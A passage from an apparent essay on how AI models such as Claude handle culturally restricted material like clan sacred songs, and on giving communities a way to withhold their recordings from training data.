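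This is the right result for the woman with the lump, but it is less satisfactory for the clan's sacred songs. Claude might decline to retell a restricted story out of respect for the clan's customs, but the clan would be relying on the model's judgement in each conversation. Anthropic warns on its *Claude's Constitution* page that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

These rules also mainly concern what a model does once it exists. If a people objects to a company collecting its recordings or launching a product in its language, the complaint is about the company's decisions, and the model cannot settle it by behaving well. Developers could give communities a way to submit such complaints, and publish which recordings they have agreed to leave out of the next model. A people would then be able to withhold what belongs to it without deciding what its members may ask the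 model.
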